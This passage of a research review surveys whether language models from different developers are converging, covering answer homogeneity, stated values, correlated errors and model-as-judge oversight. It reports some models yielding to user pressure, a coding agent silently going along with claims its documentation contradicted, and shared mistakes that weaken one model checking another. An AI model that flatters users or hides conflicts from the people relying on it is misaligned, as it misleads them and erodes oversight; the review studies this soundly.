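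These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two responses to the same request would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with pairs of responses to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, and they describe this comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) constructed a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using responses from 43 of the original models. It consists of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

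Much, but not all, of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and style. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs of responses from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The count of eight models is also ambiguous, because Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is therefore closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

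Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Of the new responses, 80.5% used a river, and the rest used many other images. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example makes models look more alike than they generally are.

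One-word answers are easier to compare than longer texts because two words either match or don't. The test in which so many models picked "serendipity" came from an early version of Parikh's census. For the latest version, he asked 105 models 96 such questions, eight times each. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for a word, oak 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and hammer 95% of the time when asked for a tool. In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of the answers were the same. The one-word format does not explain the agreement, since models that could reply at any length still chose oak 95% of the time.

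Parikh found the models' answers more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which psychologists had already recorded human answers. The models also dropped some common human second choices, such as orange among fruits. Human habits may still explain some of the concentration, since a person asked for a tool may well say "hammer" too.

To score each model, Parikh used the *surprisal* of its answers, a measure of how unusual they are among the answers of all the other models. For an answer *a*,

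*s*(*a*) = −log₂[(*n*ₐ + 1) / (*N* + *V*)],

where *n*ₐ is the number of times other models gave that answer, *N* is the number of answers they gave in the category, and *V* is the number of distinct answers. The added terms stop an answer that nobody else gave from scoring infinity. Roughly, an answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2.

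Models from the leading American developers averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese developers 1.59. Small open models averaged 2.33, and models that hobbyists or small companies had tuned for a particular character or community averaged 2.50. The answers of that last group were therefore about half as common among other models as those of the leading American models, which suggests that small new developers add variety. However, the group had only six models, and much of their variety came from picking less likely words at random. When Parikh made the most divergent models always give their most probable answer, most of them became more like the others.

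### Whether a new developer inherits the sameness

Peter and colleagues review earlier research and conclude that it has most consistently identified post-training as the main cause of the narrowing in model behaviour. Fortier and colleagues argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences that the base model already has. If post-training makes models alike, each new developer can avoid the similarity by post-training differently. If the similarity comes from the base model, a developer who fine-tunes someone else's base inherits it, and one who pretrains on the same web text will probably reproduce it.

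They first measured how similar responses were in two families of open models after each stage of post-training, using Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. Responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. Later training on people's preferences and on automatically checked answers increased the similarity only a little. Nearly the same requests produced the most uniform responses from one stage to the next.

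That left open whether fine-tuning had created the sameness or exposed it. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). They also left out comparisons that the model might favour for these topics. After training, the model still had a clear favourite comparison for every topic except hope. It had learned the form of a metaphor from the examples, but it must have had the favourites before fine-tuning.

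They then added a single metaphor for each topic and repeated the training. What happened depended on how common the comparison had been beforehand:

| Metaphor added to the training data | Share of responses that used it afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common choice | 1–12% |
| An implausible one, such as time as a sandwich | None |

With a single example of the sandwich metaphor in its training data, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its responses. But Fortier and colleagues found that five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it. Their main experiments cover five topics and one small model, and commercial developers fine-tune on far more data, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

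The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Without the "Happy to help" opening, Llama's base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. It favoured the common comparison but did not always give it. Post-training, or even a short prompt in the style of an assistant, makes the model give that comparison nearly every time. Parikh's divergent models fit this account because they gave unusual answers when sampled at random but often had the same first choice as the others.

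A developer who wants a different model can therefore get one with a small change to the training data, since seven copies among a thousand examples is not many. But the developer has to know which habit to change and deliberately train against it. Few will do so for a habit their customers haven't complained about, so a new developer's model will give the common answer by default.

Changing the prompt is an easier remedy, but it increases the variety of each model's own responses more than the differences between models. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. On one measure, this made each model's own responses 66% more varied and moved the models' average responses 26% further apart. On another measure, the distance between the average responses did not increase.

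### Judgement and stated values

Models also increasingly agree about what is important in a text, which matters more in practice than agreement on trees and metaphors because many people rely on models for summaries. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank the sentences in each of 120 web documents by importance. They compared each model's top fifth with the passages that ordinary readers had highlighted on a platform run by Glasp, where both authors work. The readers had highlighted these passages without being asked, so researchers' instructions did not shape their choices.

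Two parties may choose the same sentences just because both favour the opening of a document. To allow for this, Nakayashiki and Watanabe calculated the *excess agreement* between two sets of sentences *A* and *B*, each containing *b* sentences:

excess(*A*, *B*) = (|*A* ∩ *B*| − E|*A*′ ∩ *B*′|) / *b*.

The first term is the number of sentences the two sets share. The second is the number expected if each sentence were replaced at random with another of similar position and length. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each model or human reader chose 14. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival developers, shared 8.7 sentences, of which 5.9 were expected from position and length. The remaining 2.8, divided by 14, give an excess of 0.20. Two human readers shared 4.1, of which 3.5 were expected, for an excess of 0.04.

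The comparison over time is the most direct evidence on whether models are growing more alike. Pairs of models from 2024 had an excess agreement of 0.056, and pairs from 2026 had 0.178, about three times as much. Four models released after the analysis agreed even more closely with the leading models in the panel, at a median of 0.224. Larger models also agreed more than smaller ones, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe could not separate the effect of size from the effect of date. Part of the gap between models and people comes from the method, because the models gave their top choices, while the researchers drew each reader's choices at random from everything the reader had marked. Treating both the same way halved the gap. This difference in method affects the comparison with people much more than the comparison between 2024 and 2026.

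Models from different organisations still disagree substantially when they score texts numerically. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that OpenAI and Google models gave texts for qualities such as tone, evasiveness and specificity. The two companies' newest models agreed more than their predecessors did, but on one measure their scores still correlated at only 0.61. They still disagreed on every quality except sentiment, on which the older models had already agreed.

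Evidence about values usually comes from what models say they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. It then fitted to each model's choices a score *μ* for how much the model values an outcome and a variance *σ*² for how inconsistent its choices are. In this kind of model, the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

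P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that values two outcomes equally chooses each half the time, and as the gap between the scores grows, the choice becomes more certain. The 500 scores together describe a model's preferences, so the similarity of two models' lists shows how far they want the same things.

*Utility Engineering* found that models that did better on a general knowledge test had more similar preferences, including across developers. It suggested overlapping pretraining data as the cause but did not test this. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found that the most capable models had similar values, while smaller or older models varied more. Those smaller or older models were no closer to human values than the others. Values also differed between successive releases in the same model family, so the values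 of a developer's models can change between versions even while the leading models remain roughly similar to each other.

A serious limitation of these results is that they may not hold across deployment contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that a new deployment context changes how a model ranks countries, which suggests that a questionnaire partly measures the context rather than a fixed set of values. Two models that agree when asked the same plain question might disagree when one is deployed at a bank and the other at a charity. The convergence may still be real for the plain question, but no one has measured it in other contexts.

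Many new developers' models differ from the leaders' partly because they are less capable. These models improve as training gets cheaper, so if values and judgement become more alike as models become more capable, this source of difference will shrink. That would undermine the most natural argument for expecting new developers to add variety.

### Where developers still differ

The results are different when a request forces a model to choose between two good things. Zhang and colleagues set out to collect hundreds of thousands of such requests. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the company's board promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs.

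Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. Claude 4 Opus then scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it opposed or favoured each of the two values. The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. Of about 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of the models.

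A user who had just finished medical school asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, to be read on his birthday. Unlike most of the panel, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered sympathy but declined to write as the father. When an undecided voter asked whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. When a user asked for a stand-up routine about suicide with no limits, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 wrote one.

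Some of the values that models expressed varied by developer. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse requests outright, while Claude models usually explained their refusals. For other values, such as business effectiveness, there were large differences between individual models but not between developers.

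We can't use the 70,000 cases to estimate how often models disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke disagreement. They also tested only one model each from Google and xAI, so we can't tell whether those developers' other models share Gemini's and Grok's habits. Claude wrote the scoring guides and named the values that each response expressed, and several of the researchers work at Anthropic. A different judge might have classified some responses differently, but would probably still have found the outright refusals and the letters.

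The same experiment shows that a written specification leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. OpenAI trains its models to follow one public document, yet its five models responded very differently to thousands of requests. In one, the user wanted to build weapons for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The models used to judge compliance with the document accepted every response. Several developers could therefore adopt identical rules and still release models that treat users differently.

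Parikh's tests of models under pressure show both convergence and difference in the same behaviour. In each short conversation, a user pushes for something the model should resist. For example, one user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous, and another begs for a backdated doctor's note. Across 38 models, the oldest third gave way 43% of the time, while models released since mid-2025 gave way 23% of the time. Newer models are therefore firmer, and they are also more alike in whether they give way. If each model gave way independently at these rates, two older models would differ on whether to give way in 49% of conversations, and two newer models in 35%.

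How a model holds its ground depends on who trained it. Parikh and a group of models labelled the responses with 17 codes, and six of the codes varied by developer in a way that release dates did not explain. Anthropic's models name the user's feelings, warn of the consequences and offer an alternative. Meta's models question the user's plan. Google's models refer to their own nature or rules three times as often as the average. OpenAI's models almost never do this, and they also give fewer warnings. The finding about nature and rules is the least certain, because the models that applied this code agreed only moderately with a human reader.

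The coding agents he tested differed more starkly. He ran fourteen combinations of model and harness on six tasks, three times each. Most never took a shortcut and then passed the work off as finished. But when a user made a claim that the project's documentation contradicted, Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 never went along with it without pointing out the conflict, whereas OpenAI's Codex did so every time. This matters for safety because people who rely on an agent need to know about such conflicts.

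Each agent gave only six replies of this kind, from two tasks. Six replies are enough to distinguish an agent that always stays silent on those tasks from one that never does, but not to estimate how often either would stay silent on other tasks. An agent that stayed silent 39% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of never doing so in six replies. Kimi K3 also falls on the same side of the split as the Claude models, which is a reason not to read the split as a difference between countries or between open and closed models.

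### Whether total spread is rising

No published series tracks the total spread of model behaviour over time. The available ones each follow a single behaviour:

| Behaviour | Older models | Newer models | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess agreement on important sentences (Nakayashiki and Watanabe) | 0.056 (2024) | 0.178 (2026) | Falling |
| Surprisal of one-word answers, Gemini (Parikh) | 2.11 bits | 1.13 bits | Falling |
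| Surprisal of one-word answers, Claude (Parikh) | 2.29 bits, then 1.00 | 1.19 to 1.98 bits | Falling, then partly reversed |
| Giving way under pressure (Parikh) | 43% | 23% | Probably falling |
| Effect of adding "right?" to a question (Parikh) | +4 to +16 points | −11 to −32 points | Possibly rising |

The trend in the one-word series is weaker than the Gemini row suggests. Across six major developers, later releases gave more conventional answers, but Parikh found no overall trend once he allowed for whether a model was a developer's large flagship or a small, cheap version. OpenAI's, Google's, xAI's and Alibaba's models became more conventional. Anthropic's did too until its fifth generation, when some models became less conventional. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional of all 105 models at 1.00 bits, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 later scored 1.98. Parikh does not explain this change,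 but it shows that convergence can reverse.

The last row comes from questions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked each question both neutrally and with a tag, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" Early models agreed more often when the user added the tag, and recent ones agree less often. The tag's effect went from +4 to −28 percentage points for OpenAI's models, from +7 to −32 for Anthropic's and from +16 to −11 for Alibaba's. All three fell, but the gap between the highest and the lowest grew from 12 points to 21. Three developers are too few to establish a trend, and their first and last models were not all released at the same time. But the example shows that developers' models can grow further apart even when the developers respond to the same criticism, here that models flatter their users, because some correct for it more than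 others.

Combining the behaviours into one measure would mean deciding how much each one counts. If *S*ₖ is the spread in situation *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight, the total is Σ *w*ₖ*S*ₖ. Weighting situations by how often they arise would favour everyday questions, where models are growing more alike. Weighting them by potential harm would favour refusals and agents' candour, where developers clearly differ but nobody has a long enough record to say whether the differences are growing.

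The answer also depends on whether spread means the average difference between two models or the distance between the extremes. Suppose three models score 0, 5 and 10 on some scale of caution. The average difference is 6.7. If three new developers each release a model that scores 5, the average difference halves to 3.3, but the distance between the extremes is still 10. New models can't reduce that distance as long as the old ones stay in use.

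In the census, adding new models changed the average very little. Among the 87 models from larger developers, the most common answer in a category made up 64% of the total on average. Adding the 18 small, specialised and character-tuned models lowered this to 63%. Those models contributed many rare answers but did not displace the common ones. Weighting the models by how much people use them would probably make the change smaller still, since a few large developers supply most of the market.

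The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that behaviour becomes more varied as the number of developers grows, and for default answers and judgements of importance it counts against one. A narrower claim is more plausible, that each new developer may add a model that handles a conflict between values, or a mistaken instruction, in a way no existing model does. Such a model would barely change an average across models, but anyone working with it or supervising it would still need to know how it behaves.

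## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A model that checks another model has to be right where the first is wrong. It can't do this reliably if the two have correlated errors, meaning that they fail together more often than a baseline predicts. Researchers usually look for correlated errors in multiple-choice exams, where an answer key determines which answers are wrong. They broadly agree that models share many mistakes, but disagree about how many the baseline should predict, and therefore about whether the shared mistakes show any similarity between the models or only that they answered the same questions.

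### Why the baseline matters

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model gets 60% of the hard half right. Each still scores 80%. But if their mistakes on the hard questions are independent, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of those, which is 8% of all the questions. They share twice as many mistakes as in the first case only because the same questions are hard for both.

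These models' errors are correlated relative to a baseline that uses only their accuracy, but not relative to one that also allows for difficulty. The choice of baseline makes no difference to someone using the second model to check the first, because the second is still wrong in 40% of the cases where the first is wrong (the first is wrong in 20% of all cases, and both are wrong in 8%).

When a question has several wrong options, two unconnected models can make the same mistake more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If two models choose at random among three wrong options, they pick the same one a third of the time. If one option instead attracts 70% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unconnected models that are both wrong will agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time.

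### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models, including many that individuals have fine-tuned from other developers' models, and most of its questions have ten options. Stanford University's HELM covers models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and its questions have four options.

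| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same answer if models chose wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random baseline | 100% | 97.5% |

Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong, so their measure avoids the problem in the example of the two 80% models, where the result depended on how often both failed. Tempting wrong options can still raise agreement, and they acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others. If one option attracted about three-quarters of the wrong answers to every HELM question, unconnected models would agree 60% of the time. The average therefore doesn't show that the models have anything in common beyond being drawn to the same wrong answers.

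A few pairs are harder to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and on those questions they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting the two models, but agreement that close suggests a common source, such as a shared base model or distillation.

To find out which kinds of pair agree most, they fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the agreement rate of a pair from its characteristics. In simplified form it is

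agreement = *β*₀ + *β*₁(same developer) + *β*₂(same architecture) + *β*₃*A*₁ + *β*₄*A*₂ + *β*₅*A*₁*A*₂,

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The last term lets agreement rise further when both models are accurate. The Hugging Face version also includes characteristics such as the models' sizes, and finds more agreement between models of similar size.

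| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added if they share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if they share an architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

On HELM, accuracy matters far more to whether models make the same mistakes than whether they share a developer. Choosing a checker from a different company would therefore do little to avoid shared mistakes if both models are among the most accurate. On Hugging Face, family relationships matter more, probably because many of the models there derive from the same few base models. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since the companies whose models are on HELM often keep their architectures secret. If the most accurate HELM models also have similar architectures,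 some of the effect of architecture would appear in the regression as an effect of accuracy.

### Twenty firms and one pile of résumés

Kim and colleagues also studied a task without an answer key. They asked 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and scored 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They then subtracted the human score from each model's score. The differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies.

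That figure probably overstates how much the models err together. If a person scores a good résumé too low, every model that scores it correctly will appear too generous, so the person's mistake will look like an error the models share. Kim and colleagues note that such scores are subjective.

They then simulated a job market in which every firm is filling the same kind of post and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a model chosen at random from the 20 models, about 20% got no interview. If all the firms used the same model, they would all interview the same people and 75% would get none.

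Using different models therefore spared most of the applicants whom a single model would have shut out, even though the models' scores were correlated. Some of the remaining 20% may have been unsuitable for the post, and the simulation doesn't separate them from good applicants whom all the models underrated, so it's hard to say how many were treated unfairly.

In a further simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms did best, judged by the human scores, when they used the developers' latest models. These were more accurate than randomly chosen models but also more correlated, and here the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, although the applicants who were hired then got jobs at firms they preferred, as the theory of monoculture in hiring predicts.

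### Whether more capable models share more mistakes

The link between accuracy and agreement matters because models are becoming more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with a different measure. They too used models from Hugging Face's leaderboard, so the two studies are not fully independent.

A model doesn't simply pick an option. It gives each option a probability, and the one with the highest probability becomes its answer. If one model splits its probability 49–51 between two options and another splits it 51–49, they give different answers but hardly disagree. Goel and colleagues therefore measure agreement with the probabilities themselves:

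*c*_obs = (1/|*D*|) Σₓ Σₒ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*).

For each question *x* in the set *D*, this adds up the two models' probabilities for every option *o*, multiplied together. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. They compare this with the agreement expected from two independent models,

*c*_exp = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂)*m*,

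where *p̄* is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option, and *m* is the average of one divided by the number of wrong options. The similarity of the two models is then

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and positive values mean that they agree more often. In the example of the two 80% models, suppose each puts all its probability on one answer. With easy and hard questions mixed, they give the same answer 76% of the time, compared with the 68% expected of independent models, so *κ* = 0.08 ÷ 0.32 = 0.25. The measure therefore indicates a clear similarity between two models that are linked only by the difficulty of the questions.

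Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both exams, and on one of them it rose in all 14 subjects. The rise was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions than among base models. For instance, the similarity between Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. If so, post-training may give models the same mistakes as well as the same style.

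Changing the architecture made less difference than one might hope. A version of Falcon3 built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, was less similar to Llama than the ordinary version. But its similarity to Llama also rose after instruction tuning, from 0.02 to 0.07. This comparison involves only a few small models.

They also checked whether difficulty could explain the trend. They grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly and measured similarity within each group. Similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant part of the explanation.

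### Hard questions or shared flaws

A more detailed allowance for difficulty gives a different answer, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan showed in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They borrowed a method that psychologists use to analyse exams, called item response theory. It gives the probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly as

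P(correct) = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* reflects how easy the item is, and *aᵢ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as its own item, so that a model gets a wrong option "correct" by not choosing it. This lets *dᵢ* capture how tempting each wrong option is, as well as how hard the question is.

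They subtracted these probabilities from the models' actual results and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between each pair of models. The correlations were high, as in the earlier studies, when they assumed every item was equally difficult, but shrank greatly when they let difficulty vary. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues may have missed this because they grouped questions only by how many models got them right, which doesn't account for which wrong option is tempting.

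Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulty of each question from the models' own answers, which makes it harder to conclude that models share mistakes mainly because some questions are hard. Suppose every model in the set has learned the same false claim from the same websites, and ten questions depend on it. All the models fail these questions, so the method classifies the questions as very hard and doesn't count the shared flaw as correlation. If someone then adds models that were trained on different text and get the ten questions right, the method has to rate the questions as easier, and the flaw shows up as correlation among the original models.

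Jo and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, the correlations between them were little more than noise, though the models probably share much of their training. As they added other developers' models, the correlations among OpenAI's models rose.

Jo and colleagues repeated the test with 57 much simpler models that they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated when analysed alone, but similar when the set included other types of model. This is better evidence than the OpenAI case because the researchers knew how these models were related.

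The HELM results could therefore mean either that the models are close to independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are so alike that comparing them doesn't reveal their flaws. Jo and colleagues tried to tell which by allowing for two kinds of ability in each model instead of one. The HELM models still fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. Both explanations are consistent with that result, so Jo and colleagues left the question open.

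The models on Hugging Face formed two clusters, which roughly matched who had built the models and which family they belonged to, rather than differences between subjects such as mathematics and reading. Jo and colleagues concluded that there is some monoculture among these models. But many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned from the same bases, so this is stronger evidence about models that share a base than about models that different developers pretrained separately.

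Collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers among *m* models, one can divide the questions into at most 2ᵐ types such that the models are independent within each type. An analyst who uses enough types can therefore explain away any amount of agreement. They recommend that researchers decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, what the baseline should explain, and then report whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable baselines. It would also help to measure difficulty independently of the models, such as by how well people do on the same questions, or to include models trained on deliberately different text.

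### Predicting which pairs fail together

Tieman and Markou asked which pairs of models share more mistakes than other pairs. This comparison depends less on the overall baseline. A hard question raises the number of shared mistakes for most pairs, so difficulty explains a high average more easily than it explains differences between pairs of similar ability.

To estimate how different two models are, they used the models' ordinary writing instead of their exam answers. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, and compared the texts with a compression program. Such a program makes a file smaller by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. The *normalised compression distance* between texts *x* and *y*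 is

NCD(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)),

where *C* is the compressed size and *xy* is one text followed by the other. Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they compress to 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100) ÷ 120 = 0.42. If they have no patterns in common, they take 220 bytes together and the distance is 1.

This distance also depends on which characters a model uses and how often, but Tieman and Markou wanted to measure only how the model arranges them. They shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which keeps the characters' frequencies but destroys their order, and calculated the distances between the shuffled texts. They then used these distances to predict the original ones and kept the part that the prediction didn't explain.

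To measure shared mistakes, the researchers gave the models ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. They took all pairings of attempts in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They based the baseline on each model's overall error rate and on how often the other 36 models, when wrong, chose the same wrong answer to the same question. This accounts for tempting wrong answers much better than assuming that models choose among them at random. It doesn't fully account for difficulty, because a single error rate averages over easy and hard questions.

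They found a partial correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) between the adjusted distance and the baseline-corrected rate of shared mistakes, after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation is between rankings, so pairs with a higher distance tended to rank lower for shared mistakes. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval was entirely below zero on only four.

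Similarity of meaning between models' answers barely predicted whether the models made the same mistakes. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was −0.019 (interval −0.108 to 0.070). Most claims that models write alike rely on this measure. A developer who chose a model to check another's work because its answers read differently would have had no good reason to expect it to make different mistakes.

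The compression measure isn't strong enough to choose a checker with confidence either. Its correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank that the other factors leave unexplained. More encouragingly, the average corrected rate of shared mistakes was 0.167 among the least distant fifth of pairs and 0.086 among the most distant fifth. But the result depends heavily on the adjustment for shuffled text. Without it, and with accuracy held fixed, more distant pairs tended to share slightly more mistakes (a correlation of 0.101). Tieman and Markou had a reason for the adjustment, but another team should test it on new models before anyone relies on it.

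This association also can't show that making models write differently would make their mistakes differ, because a third factor could cause both differences. For example, models that share a developer or training data might write alike and also make similar mistakes, and Tieman and Markou did not control for this. They also did not test whether teams built from distant models perform better, or whether the association holds for agents.

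### Using one model to check another

Developers increasingly use models to mark other models' work, because human marking is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest version of this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Every model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

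Suppose the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and is right on 80% of questions. A weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right, so both are wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of these, the judge marks a further 12% as correct and gives the weaker model a score of 72%. A stronger model is right on 90% of questions, including all those that the judge gets right. It loses credit for the 10% that only it gets right, gains 6% from shared mistakes at the same 60% rate, and scores 86%. The judge therefore measures a gap of 14 points between the two models, when the true gap is 30.

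Goel and colleagues also tested judges on written answers, which are what judges usually mark in practice. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar the models were, and nine judges marked the written answers without an answer key. Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%, but one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 67% of Llama's written answers as correct and 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, its smaller relative.

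The judges also favoured similar models from outside their own family. Across all the models, a judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to it. Some of this arose because better models are both more similar to a good judge and more often right. After allowing for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. Leaderboards that only exclude the judge from the ranking therefore still favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues point out that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody can reliably make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

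Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers supplied by weaker ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The strong models became more accurate than their supervisors. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 tasks. They first trained the weaker model of each pair on the task, so it began with a higher score than the stronger one.

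| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stronger model before training | 75.1% |
| Weaker model acting as supervisor | 79.2% |
| Stronger model trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
| Stronger model trained on the correct answers | 86.3% |

The stronger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed from its supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor got right but that the stronger model got wrong after training on correct answers. When trained on the supervisor's answers instead, the stronger model got 42% of these right, compared with about 12% of the questions that both the supervisor and the model trained on correct answers got wrong. It must therefore have learned something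 from the supervisor that it could not easily have worked out for itself, and it would have learned less from a supervisor that made the same mistakes.

Anyone who wants to use a checker now has to decide what to do without knowing why models share mistakes. In the example of the two 80% models, if a user accepts an answer only when both agree, 5.9% of the accepted answers will be wrong if the models' mistakes are independent, and 10.5% if half the questions are hard. A majority vote among three such models cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4% if their mistakes are independent, but only to 17.6% if half the questions are hard. Users lose some of this protection whether the cause is difficulty or a shared flaw in training, so shared mistakes are a practical problem however the dispute over baselines is resolved.

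The best remedy depends on why the models make the same mistakes. If they fail together because the questions are hard, a checker of the same ability from another developer will fail on them too. The user would do better with a more capable checker, one that can run the code or look up the source, or a human expert. If the models have learned the same falsehoods or habits, a checker with different training might help even if it is no more capable. Using a less capable checker to get that difference is risky because it also makes more mistakes of its own. In the job-market simulation, accurate but correlated models served firms better than a random mixture, which suggests that ability should usually take priority over difference.

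Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate of each pair of judge and model against correct answers before relying on it. This is feasible for exam questions and testable code, but much harder for research or long reports, where finding the right answer may take as much effort as redoing the work.

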